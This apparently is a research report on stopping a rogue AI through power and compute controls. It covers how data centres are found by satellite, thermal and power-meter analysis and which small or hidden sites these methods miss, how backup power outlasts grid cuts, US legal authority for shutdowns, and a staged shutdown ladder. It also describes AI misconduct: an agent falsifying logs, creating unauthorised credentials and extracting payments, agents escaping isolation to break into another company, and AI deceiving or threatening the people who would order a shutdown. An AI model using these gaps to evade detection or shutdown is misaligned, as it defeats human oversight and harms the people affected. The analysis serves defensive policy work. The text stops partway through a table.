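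The gap in computing power still protects people if the successor would have to be more capable than the systems defending against it to be dangerous. But being two years behind the frontier may not matter if the successor has an ability that is dangerous however capable those systems are, such as designing a biological weapon.

A system might also improve without a frontier-scale training run, because post-training needs much less computation. A 2025 draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues would prohibit post-training above 10^23 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, one eight-H100 server could do that much computation in about a year, and 10,000 H100s could do it in seven hours. The proposed limit shows that some researchers worry about post-training that uses far less computation than training a new frontier model, though it doesn't prove that 10^23 FLOP would make a model dangerous.

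A rogue AI might also develop better algorithms. Scher and Thiergart describe algorithmic progress as mostly intellectual work, which AI may be able to automate relatively early. A rogue AI could do this thinking with little power, but it would still have to test its ideas. The companies that Denain and Wu studied spent far more on experiments and other development work than on final training runs, so power limits would affect this research too.

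Power therefore strongly limits the training of a much larger model but only weakly limits changes to an existing one. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) treat training, post-training and inference as separate activities that governments may need to restrict. They argue that once someone has trained a dangerous model, restrictions on training would matter less and governments would have to focus on inference. They hope to leave consumer computers out of any monitoring, but they think this may not be possible if advanced models have already spread or if dangerous activities need very little computation.

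### What a large site reveals

A developer planning a 150 MW site has to ask a utility for a connection or build a power plant, and usually needs permits for either. The site needs a substation to receive grid power, generators for backup, and a lot of cooling equipment. Much of this equipment is outdoors, and some of the paperwork is public.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers use these traces. They usually start with a tip from a news story, a company announcement, a database or a social media post. A New York Times story, for example, alerted them to Amazon data centres in Mississippi. Knowing that some were in Madison County, they searched satellite images of the county and found a large patch of freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings there because these looked like the ones at an Amazon site in Indiana.

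Three features together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: box-shaped cooling units with fans on top, placed on the roof or around the building; rows of backup generators along the walls; and a nearby substation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that a large building with only loading areas and trucks around its edges is probably a warehouse. It warns that layouts vary between countries. In the United Arab Emirates, for instance, substations may be indoors because of the heat.

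Permits provide some of the information missing from the images. Diesel generators pollute the air, so data centres normally need an air-quality permit for them, and the application often lists the number of generators and their capacity. Developers used to install enough backup power for the whole site, so total generator capacity was a good guide to peak demand. Epoch AI says the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup power, so researchers have to check estimates based on generator capacity against other evidence.

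To estimate a site's power, the researchers count the cooling units and measure their fans. They fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which predicts how much heat each unit can remove. Then they calculate:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from other equipment, such as power supplies and lighting. One building at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, and the water flow stated in a permit implies almost the same figure.

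Such close agreement is unusual. Where Epoch AI had another estimate for comparison, the model's predictions ranged from 77% to 118% of that estimate, and the researchers had tuned the model partly on those comparisons. Misidentifying equipment can cause a much larger error. When the researchers mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater campus for cooling towers, the model gave 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

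Construction gives early warning. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) reports that the sites it tracked take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW. Free satellite images can show land clearing and new buildings. A rogue AI that persuaded people to build it a site of this size on empty land would have trouble hiding the construction for that long.

Seeing a data centre doesn't reveal what runs inside it. Epoch AI often can't tell which company uses a site, let alone which model runs there. The Federation of American Scientists cites the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in 2024 that satellite images are of limited use because they show little about the number and type of chips or the power a site consumes. Epoch AI's cooling model partly addresses the lack of power data, but the chips still have to be inferred, usually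 from what the owner is known to have bought.

### Heat and exhaust

Ordinary satellite images show the equipment, and thermal images can show whether it is running. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an active data centre may stand out because its temperature stays in a narrow range all day as the chips run and the cooling removes their heat.

Companies already sell this kind of analysis. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a 50 MW building at the Vineland data centre with a reported start date of October 2025. Drone images from March 2026 showed all its rooftop cooling equipment in place, but SynMax concluded from its thermal review that it was not operating. In December 2025 SatVu, a British satellite company, published a 3.5-metre-resolution thermal image of a large data centre in Rockdale, Texas. SatVu says the image reveals near-real-time activity in the cooling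 systems and substations. The Rockdale site belongs to a bitcoin mining company, which illustrates the method's main weakness. Heat shows that machines are using power, but not whether they are mining bitcoin or running AI.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes using satellite and aerial images, including infrared ones, to find suspect sites for inspectors to visit. It also proposes checking data centres' designs for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear facilities.

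On-site gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which can be measured from space. Researchers used TEMPO, a NASA instrument that observes the United States every hour, to measure those from the plant that powers Colossus 2. According to *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026), this was the first time anyone had quantified such pollution from observations. Colossus 2 had a computing power demand of nearly 1 GW at the time. Each TEMPO pixel covers about 2 by 4.5 km, so the method suits very large plants, and a result at 1 GW is weak evidence about whether it would work at 15 MW.

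### What a power meter can show

If the authorities already know about a site, they can meter its power supply to get some idea of what work its chips are doing. In training, the chips calculate together and then exchange their results, usually about once a second. Power is high while they calculate and drops while they communicate. Inference has no steady rhythm, because users' requests arrive and finish at different times.

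Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that it would be difficult to tell training from inference by power use if a government was trying to deceive the inspectors. More recent work is encouraging. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a data centre that was supposed to be running inference but secretly switched to training. The rhythm of real training drifts, for example when a chip overheats and the others have to wait for it, so their method follows the rhythm as it changes instead of looking for one fixed frequency.

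With a meter that takes at least two readings a second, the method caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a site watched continuously would produce about three false alarms a day if each period counted separately. Combining a full day of data works better, catching at least 87% of runs with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run, even against the most effective disguise that Kimpson and colleagues tested.

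However, the study did not involve a real data centre. Its model of training came from earlier research on grid stability, and the researchers chose many of the settings for inference themselves. Other equipment with a similar rhythm of power use would also set off the detector.

Against a rogue AI, the method would be most useful for catching an unauthorised training run at a site that should only be serving users. If the rogue AI was running inference there, its power use would look much like that of the site's normal work. Scher and Thiergart describe another check, which compares a site's actual power draw with what its declared chips should need. This could reveal undeclared chips, but it is difficult at sites that mix old chips with new ones, or AI chips with other computers.

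### How small a site can these methods find?

Koopmanschap and Barten give the best published estimate, about 10 MW. They equate this with 10,000 H100-equivalents, rounding to 1 kW each. At 1.5 kW each, 10 MW would power about 6,700 H100s. The 10 MW limit depends on heat and equipment, so it allows more computing as chips improve. With NVIDIA's B200 chips, 10 MW would provide almost 11,000 H100-equivalents.

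The estimate relies heavily on a program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centres. The program identified every site above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. Four sites are too few to establish precisely how large a data centre must be for the program to detect it. We also can't infer from its success on large data centres how many ordinary buildings it would wrongly flag in a search of a whole country.

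Cooling equipment is an independent reason to expect a boundary around this size. Large cooling towers are economical only above about 5 to 10 MW. A 10 MW data centre can fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower.

| H100-equivalents | Power (at 1–1.5 kW each) | Cooling equipment | Others with similar electricity use |
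|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10–15 MW | Large towers or chiller plants, unusual for the building's size | Bitcoin mines, paper mills, chemical plants |
| 1,000 | 1–1.5 MW | Chillers like those at hospitals and hotels | Large hospitals, cold-storage warehouses |
| 100 | 100–150 kW | Similar to ordinary commercial air conditioning | Millions of medium-sized businesses |

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10 MW figure comes from a single analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but sites well above 10 MW could escape notice if somebody deliberately hid them. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to hide a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they can't rule out even that.

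Other organisations give higher figures because they describe what they can find in practice. The Federation of American Scientists focuses on sites of at least 50–100 MW because smaller ones may be inside existing buildings in cities. Epoch AI says it may be missing many data centres below 100 MW, which together could have significant computing power. It therefore gives a wide 90% confidence interval, 30% to 79%, for the share of the world's AI capacity that its database covers.

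The next table converts the limits in three treaty or policy proposals to power, for comparison with the 10 MW estimate. It uses the figures Koopmanschap and Barten collected from the 2025 draft treaty, *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*. The conversion uses 10^15 FLOP per second and 1.5 kW per H100.

| Proposal | Consequence | Limit in H100s | Facility power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | Monitoring | 16 | 24 kW |
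| *A Narrow Path* | Licence required | 100 | 150 kW |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Licence required | 1,000 | 1.5 MW |
| *A Narrow Path* | Prohibited | 10,000 | 15 MW |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Prohibited | 100,000 | 150 MW |

Satellites might find undeclared sites large enough to be banned under the last two rows, but they would miss most of the sites that would be monitored or licensed under the proposals. The smallest of those sites would draw only twice as much power as the single server that could run a trillion-parameter model.

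Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW, about the same as 5,500 American homes, and judge that this is probably too little to reveal a site. Several such sites could also be used together for one training run. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking AI chips from the factory instead of relying on searches for secret data centres. Fewer than 20 factories make the advanced chips that AI needs, so production is much easier to monitor than electricity use.

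Chip records have gaps as well. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work could identify the owners of most of the rest, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. If each needed as much power as an H100, those million chips would draw 1.5 GW, ten times as much as the cluster that trained Grok 4. Nothing suggests that they are all in one place or that anyone is hiding them. Many probably belong to small companies that nobody has counted.

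Most of this research is about how one government could catch another breaking a treaty. A government investigating a rogue AI on its own territory could more easily get utility records, fly aircraft over a site and send inspectors inside. Those powers would make it much easier to check a suspicious building, but they would help less in choosing which building to check if the electricity use looked normal.

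### When there is no new demand to notice

A rogue AI running on computers already in use would not need a new power connection, permit or cooling plant. It might also hardly change their electricity use, because AI servers draw most of their power even when they are not busy.

Even a large rogue operation could be hard to notice in a site's total power demand. Running 10,000 H100-equivalents takes 15 MW, which is 1.5% of the power of a 1 GW site. Epoch AI's estimates from satellite images are much too rough to reveal a difference of that size. A meter would be far more precise, but the site's demand may vary by more than 1.5% as users come and go.

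Stolen computing power would be harder to hide than the electricity it uses. If a rogue AI took over ten thousand chips, they couldn't do their normal work at full speed, and their owner would have customers complaining or research running late. The owner would therefore probably notice the missing capacity before anyone noticed a large theft in the electricity use. If the AI used only a few servers with spare capacity, neither might be obvious.

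## What happens when a data centre loses grid power?

Most data centres keep running when they lose grid power. Batteries take over at once, generators start soon afterwards, and the computers carry on until the fuel runs out. To stop a rogue AI by cutting the power, someone would have to shut off the site's batteries and generators as well as the grid supply.

### Batteries first, then generators

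Servers can crash if their power fails for even a fraction of a second, so data centres protect them with battery systems called uninterruptible power supplies (UPS). *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* (2025) explains how these systems work. Its publisher, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), is the non-profit that writes the reliability rules for the American grid.

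When the grid voltage drops, electronics in the uninterruptible power supply (UPS) immediately switch the servers to battery power. After most faults the voltage recovers within milliseconds, and the UPS switches back. If the grid stays down, the batteries supply the servers until a generator starts and takes over. Instead of batteries, some sites use a heavy flywheel that keeps a generator turning until a diesel engine can drive it.

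NERC notes that the batteries are not designed to carry the load for long. The durations below are common design values, but individual sites vary widely.

| Stage | Typical duration |
|---|---|
| Batteries carry the load | A few minutes, sometimes up to 15 |
| Generators start and take over | Ten seconds to a minute |
| Generators run on stored fuel | One to two days |
| Generators run with fuel deliveries | As long as deliveries continue and the engines last |

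Running a 150 MW site like the one that trained Grok 4 on diesel would take about 37,500 litres an hour, roughly the contents of one road tanker. A litre holds about 10 kWh of energy, and a generator turns roughly 40% of that into electricity, so each litre yields about 4 kWh. Two days of fuel would be 1.8 million litres. Blocking deliveries would eventually stop such a site, but a rogue AI would have a day or two to act.

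Epoch AI notes that the largest AI sites increasingly have too little backup power to run at full load. Training runs can restart from saved progress, so the sites' owners lose less in an outage than a bank or a hospital would. A grid cut might stop most of the computing at such a site within minutes, but a rogue AI could keep running on a single 12 kW server if that server had backup power.

### Sites with their own power plants

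Cutting grid power is even less effective against a data centre with its own power plant, because the plant already supplies the computers in normal operation. If the site also has a grid connection, it may be able to disconnect from the grid and keep running on its own plant, though it would have to reduce its load if the plant was too small.

Most of these plants burn natural gas from a pipeline and may have little fuel in storage. They can run for months while the gas flows, but if someone closes the pipeline valve, they could stop much sooner than a diesel site with full tanks would. Large batteries or a second fuel would delay the shutdown.

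### Three mass disconnections in Virginia

Three times since 2024, dozens of data centres in Northern Virginia have switched to backup power almost simultaneously after a fault on a transmission line.

The first was on 10 July 2024. A lightning arrestor, which protects against power surges, failed on a 230 kV line. Circuit breakers at the ends of the line disconnected it within a fraction of a second, then automatically reconnected it to see whether the fault had cleared. Reconnecting often works, for example when a branch has fallen off the line, but this fault was permanent, so every attempt caused another dip in voltage.

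NERC counted six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Each lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds, and voltage in the affected area fell to 25–40% of normal. About 1,500 MW of data-centre demand disconnected from the grid.

Sources disagree about how many data centres this involved. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, reports 60, while *A New Threat to Power Grids* (Blunt and Hiller, 2026) reports about 70. Part of the confusion may come from counting points on the grid as data centres, since *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (Wilson, Li and Grostefon, 2026) reports that the demand disappeared at 60 points across 25 substations.

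In February 2025 another high-voltage line failed, and Blunt and Hiller report that roughly 40 data centres switched to backup power. The data centres had been using enough electricity for more than a million homes. PJM, the region's grid operator, again puts the loss at about 1,500 MW.

The third event, on 22 July 2026, was more than twice as large. An overheated connector released a conductor on a 230 kV line owned by the utility Dominion Energy. The next table uses the preliminary timeline that Dominion presented alongside Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*.

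| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 07:56:09 | The line disconnects, reconnects at once and disconnects again |
| 07:56:25–07:56:30 | Breakers at the two ends each try again and fail |
| 07:56:33 | Data centres using 2,970 MW leave the grid |
| 07:57:25–07:57:30 | The breakers make their last attempts and stay open |
| 07:57:40 | Data centres using another 1,099 MW leave |
| Within 30 minutes | The data centres return to the grid |

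According to PJM, the first wave caused the second, because the sudden fall in demand raised the voltage and more data centres disconnected to protect their equipment. The last two attempts to reconnect the line came seconds before the second wave, so they may have contributed too.

### How much demand disappeared in July 2026?

Published figures for the July 2026 event measure different things. They range from "more than 3 GW" to nearly 4 GW, and the two waves add up to slightly more than the higher figure.

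| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| More than 3,000 MW | PJM's early public figure, about 3% of its demand |
| 3,779 MW | The fall in demand across PJM, from 99,984 to 96,205 MW |
| 3,869 MW | The fall in Dominion's zone alone, from 17,448 to 13,579 MW |
| 3,928 MW | The peak imbalance between supply and demand in PJM |
| 4,069 MW | The two waves added together |

The imbalance also depends on what power stations and neighbouring grids were doing, so it doesn't measure lost demand. The sum of the two waves may be too high because some sites could have returned before the second wave began. The timings don't match perfectly either, since PJM's demand had already fallen by 3,779 MW at 07:56:45, almost a minute before the second wave in Dominion's timeline.

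PJM and Dominion both use a rounded total of 3,800 MW, which is the best figure until they finish their review. Three sites the size of Anthropic's New Carlisle data centre would need about that much power.

### Why some sites stay on backup

A brief dip should put a data centre on battery power for less than a second. Many sites stayed off the grid for much longer because their protection systems count the dips. Typically, three dips within a minute make the system transfer the whole load to backup and keep it there until someone reconnects it by hand. NERC staff called this "3 strikes you're out" in slides from 2025.

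The July 2024 event fits this rule well. About 1,260 MW of load left the grid at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and did not return for hours.

*Mitigating Data Center Impact on Grid Stability* (Talukdar, Marti and colleagues, 2026) reports that these systems usually count a dip when the voltage falls below about 70–80% of normal. The settings follow an industry standard meant to protect individual servers, not to keep the grid stable. According to Power Magazine, owners have an incentive to switch to battery because it costs them nothing, while losing a rack of servers is very expensive. Companies have copied the same designs from site to site, so many sites react to a fault in the same way.

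Dominion's timeline for July 2026 fits the same rule, since at least three dips preceded the first wave. But neither company has confirmed this, and the quicker return suggests that some sites reconnected automatically or that their staff had learned to respond faster.

### What the Virginia events say about containment

These events are good evidence that losing the grid doesn't stop the computers. Their main limitation is that nobody was trying to shut the data centres down. In July 2024, according to NERC, the data centres' own equipment, not the utility, disconnected all the load. The sites switched to backup power as a precaution and could return to the grid whenever they wanted. If a government deliberately cut the supply, they couldn't reconnect, and the outage could outlast their fuel. None of the three events lasted long enough to test that.

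Grid operators also see only the demand on their side of the connection. NERC learned what had happened inside the buildings by talking to their owners, who had no reason to disclose failures, so some equipment may have failed without anyone outside hearing about it.

The data centres in Northern Virginia may also be better protected than a new AI campus. Dominion says the two clusters involved in July 2026 handle 70% of the world's internet traffic, and companies that provide internet services pay for a lot of backup power. A training site with generators for only part of its load could lose much of its computing in the same situation.

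### Emergency orders to use backup power

In 2026 the US government began to treat data centres' backup generators as a reserve for the grid. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Secretary of Energy order the generation or delivery of electricity in an emergency. The National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE* counts only 21 orders between 1977 and 2024, but 61 in the last two years.

Most orders under this law require power stations to keep running. The new orders let grid operators tell large customers to run their own generators instead of using the grid. Hoplamazian reports in *Power grids can't handle AI boom as summer heat triggers emergency orders* that the first came during a storm in January 2026. Between May and late July, the Department of Energy gave six more authorisations, some of them extensions, to PJM and to Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator in the central United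 States.

The Department of Energy's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026), issued on 3 July, allows PJM to call on backup generators and batteries at data centres and other large sites as a last resort before rolling blackouts, or during them. Afterwards, the sites get enough time to shut their generators down in an orderly way. The order exempts hospitals, emergency call centres, water treatment works and similar facilities.

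PJM came close to using this authority on the evening of 2 July, when its demand probably reached an all-time record. It warned large customers to be ready to switch to backup within 15 minutes, according to ReliabilityFirst, which oversees grid reliability in much of the region, but the switch proved unnecessary. PJM told Hoplamazian in late July that it had never used any of these authorisations, including the one from January. Allianz states that the department moved data centres onto backup generators in early 2026, but at least in PJM's region, the department seems only to have authorised the move.

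Another order covered 13–16 October, when warm weather coincided with maintenance at power stations. The Department of Energy's announcement, *Energy Secretary Secures Mid-Atlantic Grid Ahead of Anticipated Stressed System Conditions* (2026), estimated that the country still had more than 35 GW of unused backup generation. That total includes generators at factories and other businesses as well as data centres.

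These orders are meant to free electricity for homes and businesses while the data centres keep working. A May order affected only large customers with backup generation, according to Utility Dive. Using the same procedure against a rogue AI would move it from grid power to diesel. The procedure could still give grid operators useful practice in contacting data centres quickly, and a 15-minute warning is short by the standards of most regulation.

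### What a full stop takes

To stop every computer at a site by cutting power, someone has to disconnect the site from the grid, shut down the generators and any on-site power plant, and either disconnect the batteries or wait for them to run down. The utility can usually do only the first. The rest of the equipment belongs to the data centre, so a full shutdown normally needs the operator's cooperation or people on site.

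A data centre's backup batteries may have no single off switch. NERC describes central uninterruptible power supply (UPS) units of 2–5 MW and small ones of 3–4 kW mounted in the server racks. A site with 100 MW of IT power would need 20–50 of the large units or at least 25,000 of the small ones. But the batteries will be empty within minutes if the grid and generators are off, so preventing the generators from starting matters much more than disconnecting every battery.

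Many computer rooms also have an emergency power-off control, mainly for fires, which cuts power to the servers whatever its source. A large campus may have many such rooms. Staff could instead turn off the cooling, which would make the chips slow or shut down as they overheated, but this is less predictable and could damage equipment.

An orderly software shutdown is usually quicker and more selective than cutting the power. The operator can stop one model, often remotely, and leave everything else at the site running. Before the machines turn off, the software can finish writing files, save the state of a training run and record what each machine was doing.

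An abrupt power cut erases whatever was only in the machines' working memory. Users lose their unfinished answers, and files that a server was writing to may be damaged. A training run loses its progress since the last save. If a run on 100,000 H100s last saved an hour earlier, it loses 100,000 chip-hours. At the $2 per chip-hour implied by Epoch AI's cost estimate for Grok 4, that is about $200,000, which few people would consider a reason to hesitate if the danger was serious.

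A power loss erases the servers' working memory, which could destroy important evidence about a rogue AI. That memory may show what the AI was planning, which programs it had started and which other computers it was connected to. Investigators would want this information to find out whether it had copied itself elsewhere. Logs already written to disk would survive, as would the model's weights. Some servers restart automatically when the power returns, so the operator would have to disconnect them from the network or remove their drives before then.

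Cutting the power works even if the software can't be trusted. A rogue AI with control of the machines might block a shutdown command or make it look as if the command had worked, but it can't compute without electricity. A sensible operator would probably try a software shutdown first if that would take only minutes, with staff ready at the electrical equipment to cut the power if it failed.

### The danger of cutting many sites at once

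A sudden loss of demand can damage the grid just as a sudden loss of supply can. Power stations have to generate almost exactly as much electricity as customers use. If a lot of demand suddenly disappears, the stations briefly produce too much, their generators speed up, and the grid's frequency rises above its normal 60 hertz (Hz). Voltage also rises, because less power is flowing through the lines. If frequency or voltage rises too high, power stations disconnect to protect their equipment, which can lead to blackouts.

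In Virginia, operators kept frequency and voltage under control. Frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz in July 2024 and 60.092 Hz in July 2026. Voltage reached 7% above normal in the 2024 event, and operators switched off equipment that was holding it up. In 2026, PJM reduced the output of power stations and brought the imbalance back within its limits in nine minutes. It reported no significant effect on reliability.

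Before the 2026 event, PJM's head of operations told Blunt and Hiller that he was worried about what a loss of 3,000 or 5,000 MW would do. The grid survived a loss of about 3,800 MW in that event, but it happened on a summer morning, which doesn't prove that the grid would survive the same loss at a worse time.

A sudden loss of demand disturbs a smaller grid more. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, estimates that losing more than about 2,600 MW of demand at once would put its system at risk. Two sites as large as New Carlisle would come close to that. Owens, who runs an energy data platform, reports that sudden drops of only 400–700 MW at a large industrial customer in Texas raised the grid's frequency as high as 60.11 Hz, more than the loss of 3,800 MW did in Virginia. PJM is part of a much larger interconnected grid covering the eastern half of the continent, which absorbs such losses more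 easily.

If a government cut grid power to many data centres at once, the sudden drop in demand could cause a blackout for other customers. A rogue AI could keep running through the blackout if its data centres had full backup power. Shutting down the computers through software at many sites simultaneously would also disturb the grid, because demand falls just as suddenly when the chips go idle.

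Operators could avoid much of the risk by disconnecting sites in stages, giving power stations time to reduce their output after each stage. PJM's recovery time suggests that this would add minutes or hours to a large shutdown rather than days. Operators would also have to reconnect the sites gradually. NERC warns that the uncontrolled return of large loads can also cause problems.

New Carlisle, a single site, needs less power than the demand the grid lost in any of the three Virginia events, so PJM could probably cope with its sudden disconnection under normal conditions. The same loss might be too much for a smaller or already strained grid.

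### New rules for computational loads

On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest of these events, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to write mandatory standards for "computational loads", which include data centres and cryptocurrency mines. NERC's standards had not previously covered these sites. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) cites several disturbances that such loads had caused or made worse, and says the problem needs "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines".

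NERC has to submit the first standards, and rules for deciding which sites must register, by 31 December 2026. A plan for further standards is due by 1 March 2027. Wilson and colleagues explain that the order itself places no requirements on data centres. But once data centres have to register, breaking the standards could cost them up to about $1.6 million per violation per day.

The first phase will mainly cover how sites connect to the grid and what technical information they provide. Requirements for data centres to stay connected during brief voltage dips, known as ride-through, are expected in 2027. Irish grid operators have proposed a stricter version, under which a data centre could switch to backup during a dip but would have to return at least 90% of its demand to the grid within half a second of the voltage recovering.

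Meeting such rules appears technically possible. Talukdar and colleagues recreated the dips of July 2024 in a simulator and found that a data centre with large, coordinated batteries returned to its previous demand within a tenth of a second. Most of the researchers work for Verrus, the company that sells the design. Nobody has yet shown the same result at a full-size site during a real fault.

NERC's draft would require registration for sites of at least 50 MW that connect at 100 kV or more. At 1.5 kW per H100, a site could hold about 33,000 H100s and stay below the 50 MW threshold. FERC has separately approved a PJM registry with the same threshold. T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers 'Maximum Gen Alert'* says the registry will record each site's location and electricity supply. Such records would help the authorities find and contact a large data centre in an emergency.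 The ride-through rules would make accidental mass disconnections less likely, but they would not shorten the time a data centre can run on its own fuel.

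## Who could order a power cut, and how fast?

No American official has a clear legal power to cut a data centre's electricity at short notice in response to what an AI system inside it is doing. The companies that developed the model and run the building could act much faster, and they can stop a system without involving the utility. If they refuse or can't act, the government would probably have to go to court.

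These conclusions come largely from *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the Climate Solutions Lab at Brown University. It covers only US authority over the sites where frontier models run for users, not those where companies train them.

### Six steps for stopping a system

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses as a ladder, with a power cut as the last step.

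| Step | Action | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monitor the system and detect the problem | The developer, or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Voluntarily disconnect it from the network and revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The system has accounts or passwords that nobody knows about |
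| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5 | Force others to disconnect it from the internet | Internet carriers and exchanges, the building's operator | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
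| 6 | Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses computers abroad |

The power cut comes last because it is the least precise and most damaging step. A developer can revoke one agent's password or stop one model, whereas a utility that disconnects a building cuts off everyone in it. Even step 5, which disconnects the machines from the network, does less damage, because the machines keep running and investigators can still examine their working memory.

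The early steps already look unreliable. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. About 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took another four days to trace it to its own agents. During those four days, a utility with legal authority to cut the power would not have known which building to disconnect.

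AI companies are trying to strengthen the first few steps. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that they are experimenting with layers of defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and shut down the resources those agents need. It also reports that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

### When would anyone need to cut the power?

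A power cut matters only if the earlier steps fail, and Colgan and colleagues describe four ways this could happen. The developer may be unwilling to act because of the commercial or legal consequences. It may be unable to act because the system is operating on its own. The system may have turned the company's credentials and monitoring against it. Or the people involved may not agree quickly enough that they have lost control.

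These four problems may not be independent, because a capable system could cause all of them on purpose. For example, it could deceive or threaten the people who would order a shutdown, or send them false monitoring data so that they see nothing wrong.

People can hesitate too long even when the danger is obvious and the switch is within reach. Perez describes a February 2026 accident at a station near Boston in which a man's clothing caught in an escalator and tightened around his throat. Passengers went past him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he later died. With a rogue AI, the evidence would be harder to interpret and a shutdown would be much more disruptive.

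Colgan and colleagues illustrate the need for a power cut with a moderately dangerous agent. A mid-sized company licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations, and runs it on rented capacity in a colocation data centre, which houses many companies' computers. The licence gives the model's developer no control over the adapted agent or its hardware, so the developer can't shut the agent down.

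Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials under the company's verified billing account, so nobody has a full list of what it can reach. It extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and gives the company falsified logs that show nothing unusual. It adapts faster than the defenders.

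The data centre's operator could still switch off the rented servers (step 4). An outside order to cut the power would be needed only if the operator refused, couldn't be reached or was itself compromised. The order would work only if the authorities knew which building to disconnect and the agent couldn't quickly move elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that some agents seem able to move rapidly to almost any device, and that cutting the power is unlikely to work against them.

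So a power cut is most useful in a fairly narrow range of cases, and nobody knows what share of real incidents would fall within it.

### Why electricity law offers no quick route

Colgan and colleagues conclude that if the United States decided tomorrow to cut power to a rogue AI, neither federal nor state officials could legally do so quickly. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that the rules for the grid don't provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site. The people who wrote those rules also did not expect that events inside a computing facility could endanger people thousands of miles away.

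The federal government has emergency powers over electricity, but it has mostly used them to keep the power on. The section 202(c) orders of 2026 let data centres keep running on their own generators. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) describes how the Trump administration has used powers designed for wartime and sudden emergencies to stop utilities from retiring old coal plants. This suggests that a president can stretch these powers quite far, so an administration might try to use them to cut power to a data centre. But a utility might want its lawyers to check such an order first, and a delay of even a few hours could matter.

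The conclusion is about what officials could do lawfully. Colgan and colleagues accept that people might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in an emergency that threatened civilisation. The law is a bigger obstacle in a serious but not obviously catastrophic case, like the one with the hospital systems, because a utility that cut off the wrong customer could expect a lawsuit.

The white paper identifies five ways an order to cut the power could fail. For example, the machines could be hard to find, the site could have backup power, or it could be unclear what the law says and which institution is responsible. Changing the law would therefore solve only part of the problem.

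### How fast could a court act?

If the companies involved don't act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues consider the courts the realistic way to get a shutdown. A judge could order the data centre's operator to turn off the machines, including any running on generators or batteries that a utility can't shut off.

American judges can issue a temporary restraining order within hours in urgent cases, but the government would first have to know whom to name, find a legal basis, and present convincing evidence. In the scenario with the falsified logs, the company might honestly testify that its agent was behaving normally. Heatmap notes that the process could take long enough for a rogue agent to copy itself elsewhere.

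There is some evidence of how courts have handled harmful AI. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 incidents from a public database and resolved many of the difficult cases himself. Somebody stopped the system in 241 of the incidents, and a court did so in 41 of those. In one, a 2020 Italian ruling required the delivery company Deliveroo to change its algorithm for ranking riders because it discriminated against some of them. Lawsuits like this concern services that run for months or years in public view, so they are weak evidence of how a court would deal with an agent that could move within hours.

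The government can act much faster through a cooperative developer, without cutting power. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used an export-control directive to order Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down, according to a news report that Perez cites.

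| Source of delay | Best available evidence | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing the AI to its owner | OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Four days |
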